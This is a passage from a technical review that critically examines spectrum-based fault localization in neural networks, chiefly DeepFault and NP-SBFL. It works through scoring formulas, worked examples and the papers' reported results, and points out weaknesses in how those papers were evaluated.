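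Tarantula and Ochiai have the opposite problem. Both rank B first because it was active on four failures, although it was inactive on the other 36. Tarantula is more extreme because it gives the top score of 1.00 to any neuron that is active on no successes, whether it is active on one failure or all 40. The depth rule then decides the order of these tied neurons. Ochiai does take the number of failures into account, so a neuron active on one failure and no successes would score 0.16, below C.

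The choice of formula also matters on real networks. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), which extends the scoring from single neurons to paths through the network, compared Tarantula with Ochiai and Barinel, another fault localization measure. Ochiai and Barinel flagged many of the same neurons, while Tarantula flagged different ones, especially in convolutional networks. Pearson and colleagues found that the formula made little difference on ordinary programs, so the analogy with code fails in this respect.

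Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Fault localization of AI-enabled cyber–physical systems by exploiting temporal neuron activation*, compared the formulas' accuracy on faults whose location was known. They changed one to three weights at random in small networks that control simulated systems, such as a car's cruise control and a water tank, to produce 3,504 faulty controllers. Each test was a whole simulated run, which failed if the system broke a safety or performance requirement. They then scored the neurons and checked whether the ones with altered weights ranked near the top.

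Tarantula located the altered neurons best. Op2, which subtracts *p*/(*P* + 1) from *f*, did worst. That fraction is always below 1, so passing tests only break ties between neurons with the same *f*. On the invented neurons above, Op2 would rank C first. Lyu and colleagues suggest that activity on passing tests matters more in networks than Op2 allows for. This is also a reason to be wary of D\*, which can favour neurons that are always active.

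### What the threshold hides

A low threshold can hide a suspicious neuron. If a neuron outputs about 1 on every success and about 5 on every failure, a threshold of 0 gives it the same counts as C, while a threshold of 3 gives it the highest possible suspiciousness score.

Rashedi and Schupp set the activation threshold at 0 because this gave a reasonable spread of scores in the layers they examined. They expect higher thresholds to help when most neurons are active on most inputs. Lyu and colleagues tried thresholds at 0%, 5% and 10% of the range of neuron outputs, and 0% worked best. But they tested small controllers and counted a neuron as active if it passed the threshold at any moment in a run, so 0% may not suit an image classifier.

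A tester can check how much the threshold matters by repeating the ranking at several values. If the top ten neurons change completely between thresholds of 0 and 0.2, the ranking depends more on the threshold than on the network.

### Too few failures

A more accurate network has fewer failures to count. The three MNIST networks in the DeepFault experiments were 95% to 96.6% accurate on 10,000 test images, so they had 340 to 500 failures, or an average of 34 to 50 per class. An MNIST network with 99.5% accuracy would average about five per class. The CIFAR-10 networks were 70.1% to 76.1% accurate and had roughly 240 to 300 failures per class.

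With 40 failures, small differences in score mean little. Neuron A was active on 36 of them, but another sample of 40 could easily have given 33 or 39, which would have changed its Tarantula score from 0.64 to 0.62 or 0.66. If a dozen neurons score within that range, their order is mostly noise.

A neuron can also get a perfect Tarantula score by chance. If a neuron is active on only one image, for reasons unrelated to failure, there is a 4% chance that the image is one of the 40 failures. On average, one in 25 such neurons would score 1.00. Neuron B's association with failure is probably real, because if it were active on four images picked at random, the probability that all four would be failures is about two in a million. But neuron B can be directly involved in at most a tenth of the failures, and its Tarantula score doesn't reflect that.

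Lyu and colleagues varied the number of tests from 20 to 100 and found that larger test suites located the altered neurons significantly better. Each of their controllers failed between 10% and 90% of the full set of 100 tests, so failures were far more common than in an accurate classifier. For a classifier, a simple precaution is to score the neurons separately on two halves of the images and check whether the same ones rank highest in both.

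### Hard images and overlapping neurons

The problem of the ones and eights can also occur within a single class, because a class can contain both easy and hard images. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 digits in a class are untidy, and the network misclassifies 30 of these but only 10 of the 900 tidy ones. A neuron that responds to untidy strokes is active on 90% of the untidy digits and 20% of the tidy ones. Within each group, it is active equally often whether the network is right or wrong. Over the whole class, it is active on 29 of the 40 failures and 241 of the 960 successes, which gives it a Tarantula score of 0.74, higher than neuron A's.

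More images of the same mixture would not fix this, because the association is real and more data would only confirm it. A tester would have to compare failures with successes of similar difficulty.

*What to Blame?* (Duran, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) divides the failures more finely, by pairs of true class and wrong answer. It analyzes 4s that the network classifies as 9s separately from 4s classified as 6s. This makes sense if the two mistakes have different causes, but it leaves even fewer failures for each analysis. If a class has 40 failures spread over nine wrong answers, each pair has fewer than five on average.

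Rashedi and Schupp also tie the counts to a class, but their aim is to find neurons that push images of other classes towards a chosen target class. Their algorithm counts only images that truly belong to the target class. A failure is therefore one of these images that the network assigns to another class, which is the opposite of the mistake they want to cause.

Another difficulty is that many neurons respond to the same features. In the MNIST experiments, Eniser and colleagues altered images to raise the output of the top-ranked neuron alone. The outputs of the top ten neurons rose in 78% to 90% of cases, depending on the formula. Neurons whose outputs rise together have similar hit spectra, so all ten may rank highly because of the same few failures. Their scores then provide much less evidence than ten independent scores would, and we can't tell from the counts which of the ten, if any,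 has bad weights.

DeepFault scores each neuron by itself and selects the *k* highest-scoring ones, without checking whether they cover different failures or cause failures together. This weakens the case for the top-*k* list, although Eniser and colleagues have a good reason to look for a group, since many neurons contribute to each answer.

Scoring neurons individually can also miss a faulty combination. Suppose the network tends to fail when exactly one of two neurons is active, and to succeed when both or neither are active. Each neuron might be active on 20 of the 40 failures and 480 of the 960 successes. Both would then score 0.5 on Tarantula, the same as a neuron unrelated to failure, because the fault depends on the two neurons' joint activity.

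### From active to undertrained

Eniser and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign that a neuron is "undertrained", meaning that its weights need further training. This interpretation goes well beyond the counts, which show only that the neuron tends to be active when the network fails. For it to be correct, the neuron must also push the network towards the wrong answer, and must do so because of its own weights rather than bad values from earlier layers. Further training must also be able to correct those weights without making other answers worse.

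The hit spectrum does not record how later layers use a neuron's output. A neuron whose outgoing weights are close to zero can have a perfect score and almost no effect on the network's answer. If the weights favour the correct class, the neuron may be preventing further errors. NP-SBFL, the path-based method, partly addresses this problem by restricting the scores to neurons relevant to the network's decision.

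Evidence from language models also suggests that finding the neurons responsible for a failure and choosing which neurons to repair should be treated as separate tasks. *Mind the Gaps* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied three code-writing models that often call outdated versions of library functions. It compared the neurons that standard attribution methods identify as responsible for a failure with the neurons best able to carry a correction. The number of neurons shared by the two top groups, divided by the number of distinct neurons in both groups together, was only 0.15 to 0.20. Two lists of 100 neurons with that much overlap would share about 26 to 33.

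Gu and colleagues scored each neuron by multiplying how active it is by how strongly its output affects the choice between the right token (a word or piece of a word) and the wrong one. Of these two factors, the hit spectrum records only activity, and only as a yes or no. In three of six combinations of model and programming language, neurons chosen by the combined score led to significantly better repairs than neurons chosen by gradient-based methods, and in the other three the results were comparable. The study did not test spectrum-based scores, and outdated knowledge in a language model is a different kind of failure from a misread digit. Still, if more detailed attribution methods often select neurons that are poor places for a repair, there is little reason to assume that a simple count does better.

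The controller experiments are more encouraging. Lyu and colleagues measured how many altered neurons appeared in lists of up to 20% of the network, using a combined score on which random selection gets about 0.10. With the activation rule closest to DeepFault's, the counts averaged 0.20 over twelve combinations of controller and requirement, though they did slightly worse than random selection in two of them. The counts can therefore help identify a neuron with a bad weight, at least when the fault is an abrupt change to a few weights in a small network. Ordinary training is more likely to leave small errors in many weights, so there may be no particular neuron to find.

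Lyu and colleagues also scored neurons with their best activation rule, which counts a neuron as active when its output rises over time, and used an automatic search to change the weights of the high-scoring ones. All 18 controllers they tried then passed every test, including six whose faults came from poor training instead of deliberate changes. Changing the selected neurons was therefore enough to repair the controllers. But the researchers did not try repairing randomly chosen neurons for comparison, and a search that can adjust every weight of several neurons at once might succeed with many different sets of them.

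## How DeepFault was tested

Nobody knew which neurons in the test networks were faulty, so Eniser and colleagues could not check DeepFault's rankings directly and tested a prediction instead. If the top-ranked neurons have badly trained weights, making those neurons more active should send bad values through the rest of the network and turn right answers into wrong ones. The second half of DeepFault produces altered images for this test.

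### Altering an image to excite chosen neurons

The program starts from an image that the network classifies correctly. For each suspicious neuron and each pixel, it computes a gradient, which is how fast the neuron's output rises as the pixel gets brighter. It then averages each pixel's gradients over all the suspicious neurons, multiplies the average by a step size and adds the result to the pixel. No pixel may change by more than 10% of its full range, and every pixel must stay between black and white.

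Suppose there are two suspicious neurons, pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the step size is 1. At one pixel the neurons' gradients are 0.12 and 0.04, which average 0.08, so the pixel gets brighter by 0.08. At a second pixel they are 0.3 and 0.2, which average 0.25, but the limit cuts the change to 0.1. At a third they are 0.2 and −0.2, which cancel out, so the pixel doesn't change even though both neurons respond to it.

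Unlike an ordinary adversarial attack, this calculation doesn't use the correct class or any wrong one, so any mistake the network makes is a side effect of exciting the neurons. The experiment is therefore more informative about the neurons than a direct attack would be.

The networks used a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by 0.01 instead of turning them into zero. This matters because suspicious neurons are often inactive on images that the network gets right. Under an ordinary ReLU, an inactive neuron has a gradient of zero, so the method could not raise its output.

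The alterations usually raised the outputs of the targeted neurons, as intended. This happened in 91% to 99% of cases on MNIST, depending on how many neurons the program targeted, and in 88% to 92% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 average includes a weaker result for D\*, whose neurons responded in only 65% to 81% of cases, compared with at least 91% for Tarantula's and Ochiai's. Any increase counted as a success, so a neuron could pass this check without crossing its activation threshold.

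### What happened to the answers

Eniser and colleagues tested DeepFault on three fully connected MNIST networks and three convolutional CIFAR-10 networks. For each network, formula and number of targeted neurons (*k*), they altered 100 images, ten from each class. For comparison, they altered 500 images over five independent runs to excite randomly chosen neurons.

The networks classified all of these images correctly before the alteration. The table gives the share they still classified correctly afterwards, so lower numbers mean that exciting the neurons caused more errors.

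| Network | *k* | Tarantula | Ochiai | D\* | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST_1 (5 layers of 30 neurons) | 1 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| MNIST_2 (6 layers of 25) | 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| MNIST_3 (8 layers of 20) | 1 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| MNIST_1 | 10 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| MNIST_2 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| MNIST_3 | 10 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
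| CIFAR_1 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| CIFAR_2 | 10 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| CIFAR_3 | 10 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

On MNIST_1, the network classified 16% of the images correctly when the single neuron that Ochiai ranked first for each digit was excited, compared with 59% for a random neuron. The network also became more confident in its mistakes. Its average loss was 6.19 with Ochiai's neurons, meaning it typically gave the right digit a probability of about 0.2%, compared with 2.42, or about 9%, with random ones.

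Each figure is based on 100 images, so differences this large are very unlikely to come from the choice of images. But at *k* = 1, each figure for a formula depends on at most ten neurons, one per digit, so a few unusually influential neurons could account for much of the result. The pattern repeats in all three MNIST networks for Tarantula and Ochiai. D\* is less consistent, since on MNIST_2 its top neuron reduced accuracy no more than a random one did.

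Exciting a single random neuron also made between 41% and 61% of the MNIST answers wrong, so a large part of the effect has nothing to do with suspiciousness.

The gap between suspicious and random neurons is wider with ten neurons than with one, mostly because the random neurons do less damage. On MNIST_3 the share of surviving answers rises from 0.39 to 0.87 for random neurons and hardly changes for suspicious ones. Much of this is probably because ten random neurons have unrelated gradients, which partly cancel when the program averages them, as at the third pixel in the example. Highly ranked neurons tend to rise together, so their gradients reinforce each other. The comparison at *k* = 1 doesn't have this problem, but a fairer one at *k* = 10 would use random groups of neurons that also tend to be active together.

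The CIFAR-10 results are mixed. Exciting Tarantula's neurons hurt performance more than exciting random ones on all three networks. Ochiai's did on two, but on CIFAR_3 the figures were close, at 0.88 against 0.91. Eniser and colleagues found no significant difference between D\* and random neurons on any CIFAR-10 network, and at *k* = 10 D\* did slightly worse than random. On CIFAR_2, exciting D\*'s top ten neurons changed none of the 100 answers. They concluded that no formula was best overall, with Ochiai ahead on two of the MNIST networks and Tarantula on CIFAR-10.

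### How much the images changed

On MNIST, the images for suspicious neurons changed only slightly more than those for random neurons, so the size of the change alone is unlikely to explain the extra mistakes. The sum of absolute pixel changes averaged 40.3 to 41.5 for the three formulas and 39.2 for random neurons.

The averages that Eniser and colleagues report for MNIST suggest that the 10% limit often constrained the images, although they write that it rarely did. The changes to an image add up to about 41 on average, and their Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of their squares) is about 2. Both averages are consistent with about 410 of the 784 pixels changing by the full 0.1 and the rest not changing. Many of the unchanged pixels were probably black background that the method tried to darken. The limit therefore largely determined the size of the change, and a different limit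 could have given quite different accuracies. Eniser and colleagues left other settings for future work.

On CIFAR-10 the changes were smaller relative to the pixel range. The paper reports them as less than 0.03% of the maximum possible change, but it seems to have swapped two columns, because the listed Euclidean lengths are larger than the sums of absolute changes, which is impossible. With the columns swapped back, the average change is at most about 0.9%, which is still very small.

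Images for Tarantula's neurons changed more than those for random neurons, by a Euclidean distance of about 180 compared with 122, so some of Tarantula's advantage on CIFAR-10 may come from larger alterations. Ochiai's images changed by only 110, so its strong results on CIFAR_1 and CIFAR_2 are better evidence than Tarantula's.

### Where the suspicious neurons were

Eniser and colleagues also report that exciting suspicious neurons in deeper layers was more likely to change the network's answer. They attribute this to the greater influence of deeper layers on the final decision.

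In MNIST_3, most of the top ten neurons were in layers 4 to 8 under every formula. Those layers hold 62.5% of the hidden neurons, so random selection would also put a bare majority there. DeepFault also ranks deeper neurons first when scores tie, which favors the same layers. The formulas disagreed in CIFAR_3, where D\* put most of its top 50 neurons in the early layers but Tarantula did not.

Eniser and colleagues argue that the damage done by Tarantula's neurons on CIFAR-10 shows that those neurons are suspicious, and they attribute D\*'s poor results to the early position of its neurons. But if depth decides how much damage a neuron can do, Tarantula may have succeeded only because it chose deeper neurons.

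DeepFault tried to control for depth by choosing random neurons whose distribution resembled that of the suspicious ones. On MNIST, where the formulas chose similar layers, this makes depth an unlikely explanation. The control is weaker on CIFAR-10, because the results contain only one random baseline per network and value of *k*, and a single set of random neurons can't match both Tarantula's layers and D\*'s. If the random neurons were deeper than D\*'s on average, that would help explain why they did more damage.

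### Influence is not fault

The five random runs make it unlikely that the baseline result was due to chance, and the similar distances on MNIST rule out larger image changes as an explanation for the difference. In the MNIST networks, the scores for a given digit identify neurons that move images away from that digit more effectively than random neurons in similar layers. The hit spectrum evidently contains some information about what a neuron does.

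A high suspiciousness score does not show that a neuron's weights are wrong. For example, a hypothetical neuron might respond to a closed loop at the top of a digit, which helps to distinguish a 9 from a 4 with an open top. Say the network classifies 950 of 1,000 4s correctly and misreads the other 50, mostly as 9s. The neuron is active on 45 of the misread 4s, because their tops are nearly closed, and on 95 of the correctly classified ones. Its Tarantula score for the digit 4 is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9, which would put it near the top of most lists of suspicious neurons.

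If the program alters a correctly classified 4 to excite this neuron, it adds traces of a closed loop, and the network may well classify the image as a 9. The neuron then passes DeepFault's test, even though it does what a good digit classifier needs. Retraining or removing it might correct a few 4s but cause errors on many 9s. Neurons like this are especially likely to rank highly because DeepFault scores each class separately, and images that the network confuses with a neighbouring class often contain features of that class.

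Research on healthy networks also shows that a few neurons can have a very large influence. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou scored parts of a network by how much each contributes to its performance, accounting for interactions between them. Removing the 30 highest-scoring filters (small sets of weights that slide across a picture) from Inception-v3, a large photograph classifier, made its accuracy collapse. An experiment that disturbs neurons and counts the resulting mistakes would rate such filters as highly as faulty ones, even though the network depends on them for its correct answers.

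Eniser and colleagues could have tested the faults more directly by taking images that the network misclassified, reducing the activity of the suspicious neurons, and counting how many answers became correct. To catch the loop neuron, they would also have had to count how many correctly classified 9s became misclassified. They left repair to future work, and others have since tried it.

The DeepFault experiment also used the same test set to choose the neurons and the images. This probably causes little direct bias on MNIST, because each neuron's score for a digit depends on roughly a thousand images, and the program altered only ten of them for each formula. The bigger problem is that the experiment has no fresh images on which the network made natural mistakes, so it can't show whether a neuron that was active on past failures will also be active on future ones, or whether its high score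 was partly chance. The NP-SBFL study later reran DeepFault as a baseline, but again evaluated it by the altered inputs it produced.

### Predicting failures on unseen cases

Kanwal and colleagues used a stricter test for VoxelSBFL, their method for robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models. These models take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. VoxelSBFL divides the space around the robot into small cubes, called voxels. It treats each voxel as a line of code and each attempt at the task as a test. An attempt covers a voxel if the tip of the arm enters it, and fails if the robot does not complete the task. The four counts and the formulas are the same as for a program.

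To score a new attempt, the method converts the voxel scores to percentile ranks, from 0 for the least suspicious voxel to 1 for the most suspicious. The attempt's score is the highest rank among the voxels it entered, because one bad region may be enough to put an attempt at risk.

Kanwal and colleagues collected 96,000 simulated attempts to pick up an object, using four models. They ran ten batches for each combination of model, scene-generation method and number of scenes. They scored each batch using a suspiciousness map built from the other nine, so the outcomes in a batch did not affect its scores.

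The metric was ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two failed attempts score 0.9 and 0.6, and two successful ones score 0.7 and 0.3. The failed attempt scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

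The best result was a macro ROC-AUC of 0.704, an average that weights every combination equally. Given one failed and one successful attempt, the map therefore identifies the failed one about 70% of the time. ROC-AUC differs from accuracy because always predicting failure would be 71% accurate for one of the four models, which failed in 71% of its attempts, but would have an ROC-AUC of only 0.5.

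Two less familiar formulas, Harmonic Mean and Rogot2, tied for this result and led for all four models, with values from 0.665 to 0.746. Choosing the best of 34 formulas after seeing the results inflates the figure a little, but the two still led when the researchers left out each model in turn. Tarantula reached 0.655. Ochiai, which had done well on the MNIST networks, reached 0.471, slightly worse than guessing.

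Ochiai probably failed because it favors voxels that every attempt enters, much as D\* favors neurons that are always active. If every attempt starts from about the same position, they all enter the same first voxels. When 66% of attempts fail, as with one of the models, Ochiai gives such a voxel a score of √0.66, or about 0.81. A voxel that 30% of the failed attempts and no successful attempts enter gets only √0.30, or about 0.55. Each attempt's score is the highest score among the voxels it enters, so the starting position would then determine the score of nearly every attempt.

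Tarantula's performance depended heavily on voxel size. With the 0.01-unit voxels, its ROC-AUC fell to about 0.53 and with 0.05-unit voxels it rose to about 0.73, higher than the headline result from the main experiment, which used 0.02-unit voxels. Smaller voxels contain fewer attempts, so more of them will have a perfect Tarantula score by chance, like neurons that are active on only one or two images.

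Harmonic Mean also improved with more data, with its ROC-AUC rising from 0.55 with 10 training attempts to 0.65 with 200. Larger training sets also covered a larger share of voxels, but among sets of the same size, those with higher coverage did not predict failures significantly better under any of the 34 formulas. More evidence about each region seems to have helped at least as much as reaching new regions.

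Seven simpler measures, based on how unsteadily the robot moved, scored below 0.704, with the best reaching 0.655. A measure of how far the arm strayed from an ideal path did better, at 0.756, but it requires the positions of the object and the goal. The suspicious regions were largely specific to the original task. When Kanwal and colleagues applied the maps to a different task, moving one object near another, Harmonic Mean fell to 0.572, while the best measure of unsteady movement reached 0.617.

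This experiment provides better support for a narrower claim than DeepFault's, showing that the counts can help predict natural failures that weren't used in the scoring. It doesn't show that a suspicious voxel causes failure, and Kanwal and colleagues had no faulty voxel to find. The score also uses the whole attempt, including what happens after the robot misses the object. A voxel could score highly because the arm tends to end up there after a mistake, in which case the map would detect the failure too late to prevent it.

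The same design would work for neurons. A tester could score neurons on half of the test images, rank the other half by how active the suspicious neurons are, and calculate how often a misclassified image ranks above a correctly classified one of the same class. The network's confidence in its answer would be a natural baseline, since it needs no extra computation. A good result would show that the scores reflect more than chance. But a neuron that responds to untidy handwriting would also do well, because untidy digits are hard to read in both halves.

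## Suspicious paths of neurons: NP-SBFL

DeepFault scores a neuron without accounting for how later layers use its output. In *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee propose a successor, NP-SBFL, which first identifies the neurons that supported the network's answer on each image and counts only those. It then takes the most suspicious neurons from every layer, treats them as a path through the network, and alters images to excite the whole path. The paper reports a "fault detection rate" of 96.75% for NP-SBFL and 89.90% for DeepFault, but neither number is the percentage of faults found.

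### Tracing an answer back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation is a technique for explaining a network's answers. It takes the score of the class that the network chose (the output neuron's value before softmax) and divides it among the neurons that produced it. The calculation starts at the output and moves back one layer at a time. The relevance *R* of neuron *j* is

*R*ⱼ = sum over *k* of (*a*ⱼ × *w*ⱼₖ ÷ *z*ₖ) × *R*ₖ

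Here *a*ⱼ is the neuron's output, *w*ⱼₖ is the weight from *j* to neuron *k* in the next layer, and *z*ₖ is the total input *k* receives from *j*'s layer. The bracketed term is *j*'s share of that input.

Suppose the last hidden layer has two neurons, X and Y, with outputs 2 and 1. Their weights into the chosen class are 1.5 and −1, so X contributes 3, Y contributes −1, and the class's score is 2. X's relevance is (3 ÷ 2) × 2 = 3, and Y's is −1, which is negative because Y lowered the class's score. The layer before has neurons U and V. U supplied 80% of X's input and half of Y's, and V supplied the rest. U's relevance is therefore 0.8 × 3 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1.9, and V's is 0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.1. Leaving biases aside, the relevance in each layer adds up to the original score of 2.

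The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If two neurons contribute 3 and −2.9, their shares of the total are 30 and −29, so a small change in either output can change the relevance greatly.

### From relevance to suspiciousness

In each layer, NP-SBFL selects the smallest set of neurons whose combined relevance exceeds a fixed fraction of the score. These are the critical neurons for that image. Hashemifar and colleagues set the fraction at 0.7. In the example, the combined relevance must exceed 1.4, so X alone is critical in the last hidden layer and U alone in the layer before it.

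The program then builds a hit spectrum as DeepFault does, except that an image adds to a neuron's counts only if the neuron was critical for that image. It ranks the neurons within each layer and takes the top *k* from every layer as the suspicious path.

Counting only critical neurons removes one weakness of DeepFault but makes another worse. A neuron with outgoing weights near zero has almost no relevance, so it drops out. The problem is with neurons like the one that responds to a closed loop, which rightly helps to distinguish a 9 from a 4. When the network misreads a 4 as a 9, this neuron supports the answer and may well be critical. When the network reads a 4 correctly, the neuron counts against the answer, so it can't be critical and the program ignores its activity. Its Tarantula score for the digit 4 would rise from 0.9 to 1, although nothing is wrong with it.

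The counting also gives the same Tarantula score to neurons with very different records, which the paper doesn't discuss. The networks use ReLU, and a neuron counts as active if its output is above zero. A critical neuron must have positive relevance, and a neuron with an output of zero has none. Every critical neuron is therefore active, and the two counts for inactivity stay at zero. Tarantula compares a neuron's activation rate on failures with its rate on successes. Here both rates are 100%, so every neuron that was critical for at least one failure and one success scores 0.5. A neuron that was critical for 36 failures and 480 successes gets the same score as one that was critical for a single failure and 900 successes.

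With the same counts, Ochiai becomes the square root of *f* ÷ (*f* + *p*), the share of failures among the images that count for the neuron. Barinel, the third formula in the study, is that share itself, so the two must rank neurons in the same order. Consistent with this, NP-SBFL's accuracies with Ochiai and Barinel are identical in 16 of 18 combinations of network and *k*, while those with Tarantula differ. However, the activation rates for Ochiai and Barinel differ, which couldn't happen with identical neurons and images, so some tables may come from separate runs. The different neurons selected with Tarantula in these experiments are therefore poor evidence that the formulas themselves rank neurons differently when applied to networks.

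The word "path" also overstates what NP-SBFL finds, because the method ranks each layer separately and doesn't check that the chosen neurons have strong connections or were critical for the same images. For example, one neuron might rank highly because of 4s that the network misclassified as 9s, and the next because of 4s misclassified as 6s. There may then be no real image for which every neuron on the path is critical.

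### Exciting a whole path

DeepFault changes an image once, using the average gradient of all the suspicious neurons. This can fail on a path, because a change that excites a neuron in a late layer may switch off one in an early layer. Hashemifar and colleagues' answer is multi-stage gradient ascent, which works through the layers in order. At layer *L*, it changes the image to reduce

loss = −*a*_L + sum over earlier layers *l* of (−*a*_l + |*a*_L − *a*_l|)

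where *a*_L is the output of the target neuron in the current layer and *a*_l is the output of a target neuron in an earlier one. With two layers, the loss equals minus twice the smaller output. If the outputs are 0.2 and 0.9, for example, the loss is −0.9 − 0.2 + 0.7 = −0.4. Reducing it raises the weaker neuron, so the path can't gain by letting one neuron die while another grows.

The formula works less well on deeper networks. With three layers, if the newest neuron has the largest output, the loss is *a*₃ − 2*a*₁ − 2*a*₂, and reducing it lowers that neuron's output. The formula also compares raw outputs from different layers, which may have quite different ranges.

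### DeepFault on thousands of images

The rerun is the most useful part of the study for judging DeepFault. Hashemifar and colleagues altered every test image that their networks classified correctly (9,512 to 9,631 digits and 7,066 to 7,634 CIFAR-10 photographs), whereas the original experiment altered 100 images per setting. The table gives the percentage that the networks still classified correctly afterwards. NP-SBFL here means the version with multi-stage gradient ascent.

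| Network | *k* | DeepFault, Tarantula | DeepFault, Ochiai | NP-SBFL, Tarantula | NP-SBFL, Ochiai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST_1 | 1 | 38.2 | 53.7 | 47.5 | 46.5 |
| MNIST_2 | 1 | 43.8 | 48.9 | 34.0 | 33.0 |
| MNIST_3 | 1 | 62.3 | 56.2 | 26.0 | 38.2 |
| MNIST_1 | 10 | 56.5 | 68.4 | 34.2 | 41.0 |
| MNIST_2 | 10 | 71.9 | 68.6 | 35.1 | 34.5 |
| MNIST_3 | 10 | 80.2 | 78.4 | 30.5 | 24.2 |
| CIFAR_1 | 10 | 42.3 | 47.8 | 30.8 | 31.6 |
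| CIFAR_2 | 10 | 62.6 | 61.8 | 38.0 | 20.4 |
| CIFAR_3 | 10 | 93.0 | 99.2 | 41.2 | 25.5 |

In the rerun, DeepFault lowered accuracy much less than in the original experiment. On MNIST_3, exciting Tarantula's top ten neurons reduced accuracy to 80.2%, compared with 13% in the original. The new figure is close to the 87% originally measured when random neurons were excited. On CIFAR_3, exciting Ochiai's top ten changed less than 1% of the answers.

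Eniser and colleagues ran the original experiment in Keras with leaky ReLU, while the rerun used PyTorch with ordinary ReLU, which makes inactive neurons hard to excite. The networks had the same layer sizes but were trained separately. Hashemifar and colleagues kept DeepFault's original step sizes and its 10% limit on pixel changes, so those settings can't explain the gap. The rerun's larger sample makes its percentages more precise, but each still depends on one trained network.

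The rerun has no random neurons for comparison, which is a serious omission. In the original experiment, exciting one random neuron spoiled about half of the MNIST answers. Without that baseline, the 38.2% on MNIST_1 might reflect the neuron's suspiciousness or just the effect of pushing an image in almost any direction.

### Better neurons or bigger changes?

NP-SBFL left fewer correct answers than DeepFault for both formulas in every row except the first, where Tarantula gave the opposite result. Hashemifar and colleagues conclude that paths locate faults better than single neurons, but the two methods' results are not directly comparable.

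NP-SBFL selects *k* neurons from every layer, while DeepFault selects *k* from the whole network. With *k* = 10 on MNIST_3, NP-SBFL selects 80 of the 160 hidden neurons and DeepFault selects 10. With Tarantula, NP-SBFL's absolute pixel changes to the digits added up to about twice DeepFault's, and the largest change to any pixel averaged 18% of the pixel range, compared with 10% for DeepFault.

The study includes a version that picks the path as NP-SBFL does but excites the neurons by plain gradient ascent, which separates the choice of neurons from the way of exciting them. On MNIST_1 with Tarantula and *k* = 10, this version left 81.6% of the answers correct, compared with 34.2% for multi-stage ascent and 56.5% for DeepFault. Over the twelve combinations of Tarantula or Ochiai with MNIST_1 or MNIST_2, it lowered accuracy more than DeepFault in six and less in six, even though it could change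 pixels by up to 50%. Most of NP-SBFL's advantage on these networks therefore seems to come from how it alters the images. A fair test of the path idea would be to excite random critical neurons by the same multi-stage method, with the same total change to each image.

The method also fooled the CIFAR_2 design on four other image collections, leaving it with an accuracy between 20% (on traffic signs) and 43% (on Caltech101, a collection of 101 object categories). These tests also lacked a random baseline. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, the largest pixel change averaged 108 on a scale of 255, which is substantial.

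### What the "fault detection rate" measures

For each setting, the paper reports the percentage of altered images that activated the suspicious neurons or path, both among all altered images and among only those the network got wrong. The "fault detection rate" is the second percentage, averaged over 18 settings. Nobody planted a fault in these networks, and the rate doesn't depend on how many images the network got wrong.

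This can be misleading, as on CIFAR_3, where DeepFault with Ochiai scores 100% at all three values of *k* although the network misclassified only 34 to 58 of the 7,634 altered images. All the altered images activated the suspicious neurons, including the 99% that the network classified correctly. A neuron that is active on every input would always score 100%.

The activation rate for failing images is informative only when compared with the rate for all altered images. For NP-SBFL with Tarantula, an average of 96.76% of failing images activated the path (the paper gives 96.75%), compared with 96.92% of all altered images. For DeepFault with Ochiai, the averages are 89.90% and 86.75%. On this evidence, activation hardly separates failing images from passing ones, and DeepFault does slightly better than NP-SBFL, which was reported to outperform it.

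Activation rates approach 100% as *k* grows, so averages over all the settings hide some detail. An image apparently counts if it activates any of the chosen neurons in a layer, and with ten neurons nearly every image does. The settings with *k* = 1 are more informative. Combining their activation rates with the accuracies gives separate failure rates for images that activated the suspicious neuron or path and images that didn't.

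| Network | DeepFault (Ochiai), active | DeepFault (Ochiai), inactive | NP-SBFL (Tarantula), active | NP-SBFL (Tarantula), inactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST_1 | 48% | 31% | 54% | 34% |
| MNIST_2 | 70% | 32% | 63% | 74% |
| MNIST_3 | 56% | 29% | 71% | 86% |

With DeepFault, images that activated the top neuron failed more often on all three networks. This is better evidence for DeepFault than the headline rate, but it could also mean that some images were easier to perturb, so the same change both activated the neuron and made the network's answer wrong. With NP-SBFL, images that activated the path failed less often on two of the three networks.

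A different problem with Tarantula's results for DeepFault is that many images failed without activating the suspicious neurons. Its lowest accuracy in the rerun was the 38.2% on MNIST_1, so 61.8% of the images failed, but only 7.25% of those activated the suspicious neuron. Tarantula tends to favour neurons that are rarely active, and the alteration usually didn't switch this one on. On CIFAR_1 with *k* = 10, 57.7% of the images failed and none activated the suspicious neurons. A ReLU neuron that stays at zero passes nothing to the next layer, so the changes to the images must have misled the network through other neurons.

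Hashemifar and colleagues also report rank correlations of 0.90 to 1.00 between the coverage of critical paths and the number of failed tests, where 1 means that both measures put the settings in the same order. But they seem to have correlated the two sets of activation percentages with each other. For DeepFault with Ochiai, doing so reproduces the published values of 0.93 on MNIST and 0.91 on CIFAR-10. Neither set measures failure rates. Both mostly depend on how easy the chosen neurons are to activate, so they rise and fall together.

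Replacing the second column with the actual share of images that failed gives correlations of −0.62 on MNIST and −0.46 on CIFAR-10. For NP-SBFL with Tarantula, the correlation is −0.06 on MNIST and 0.68 on CIFAR-10, where all the activation rates lie between 99.09% and 100%. The near-perfect correlation between coverage and failure disappears, though each figure comes from nine settings, too few to establish a relationship in either direction.

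### Using relevance to decide what to test

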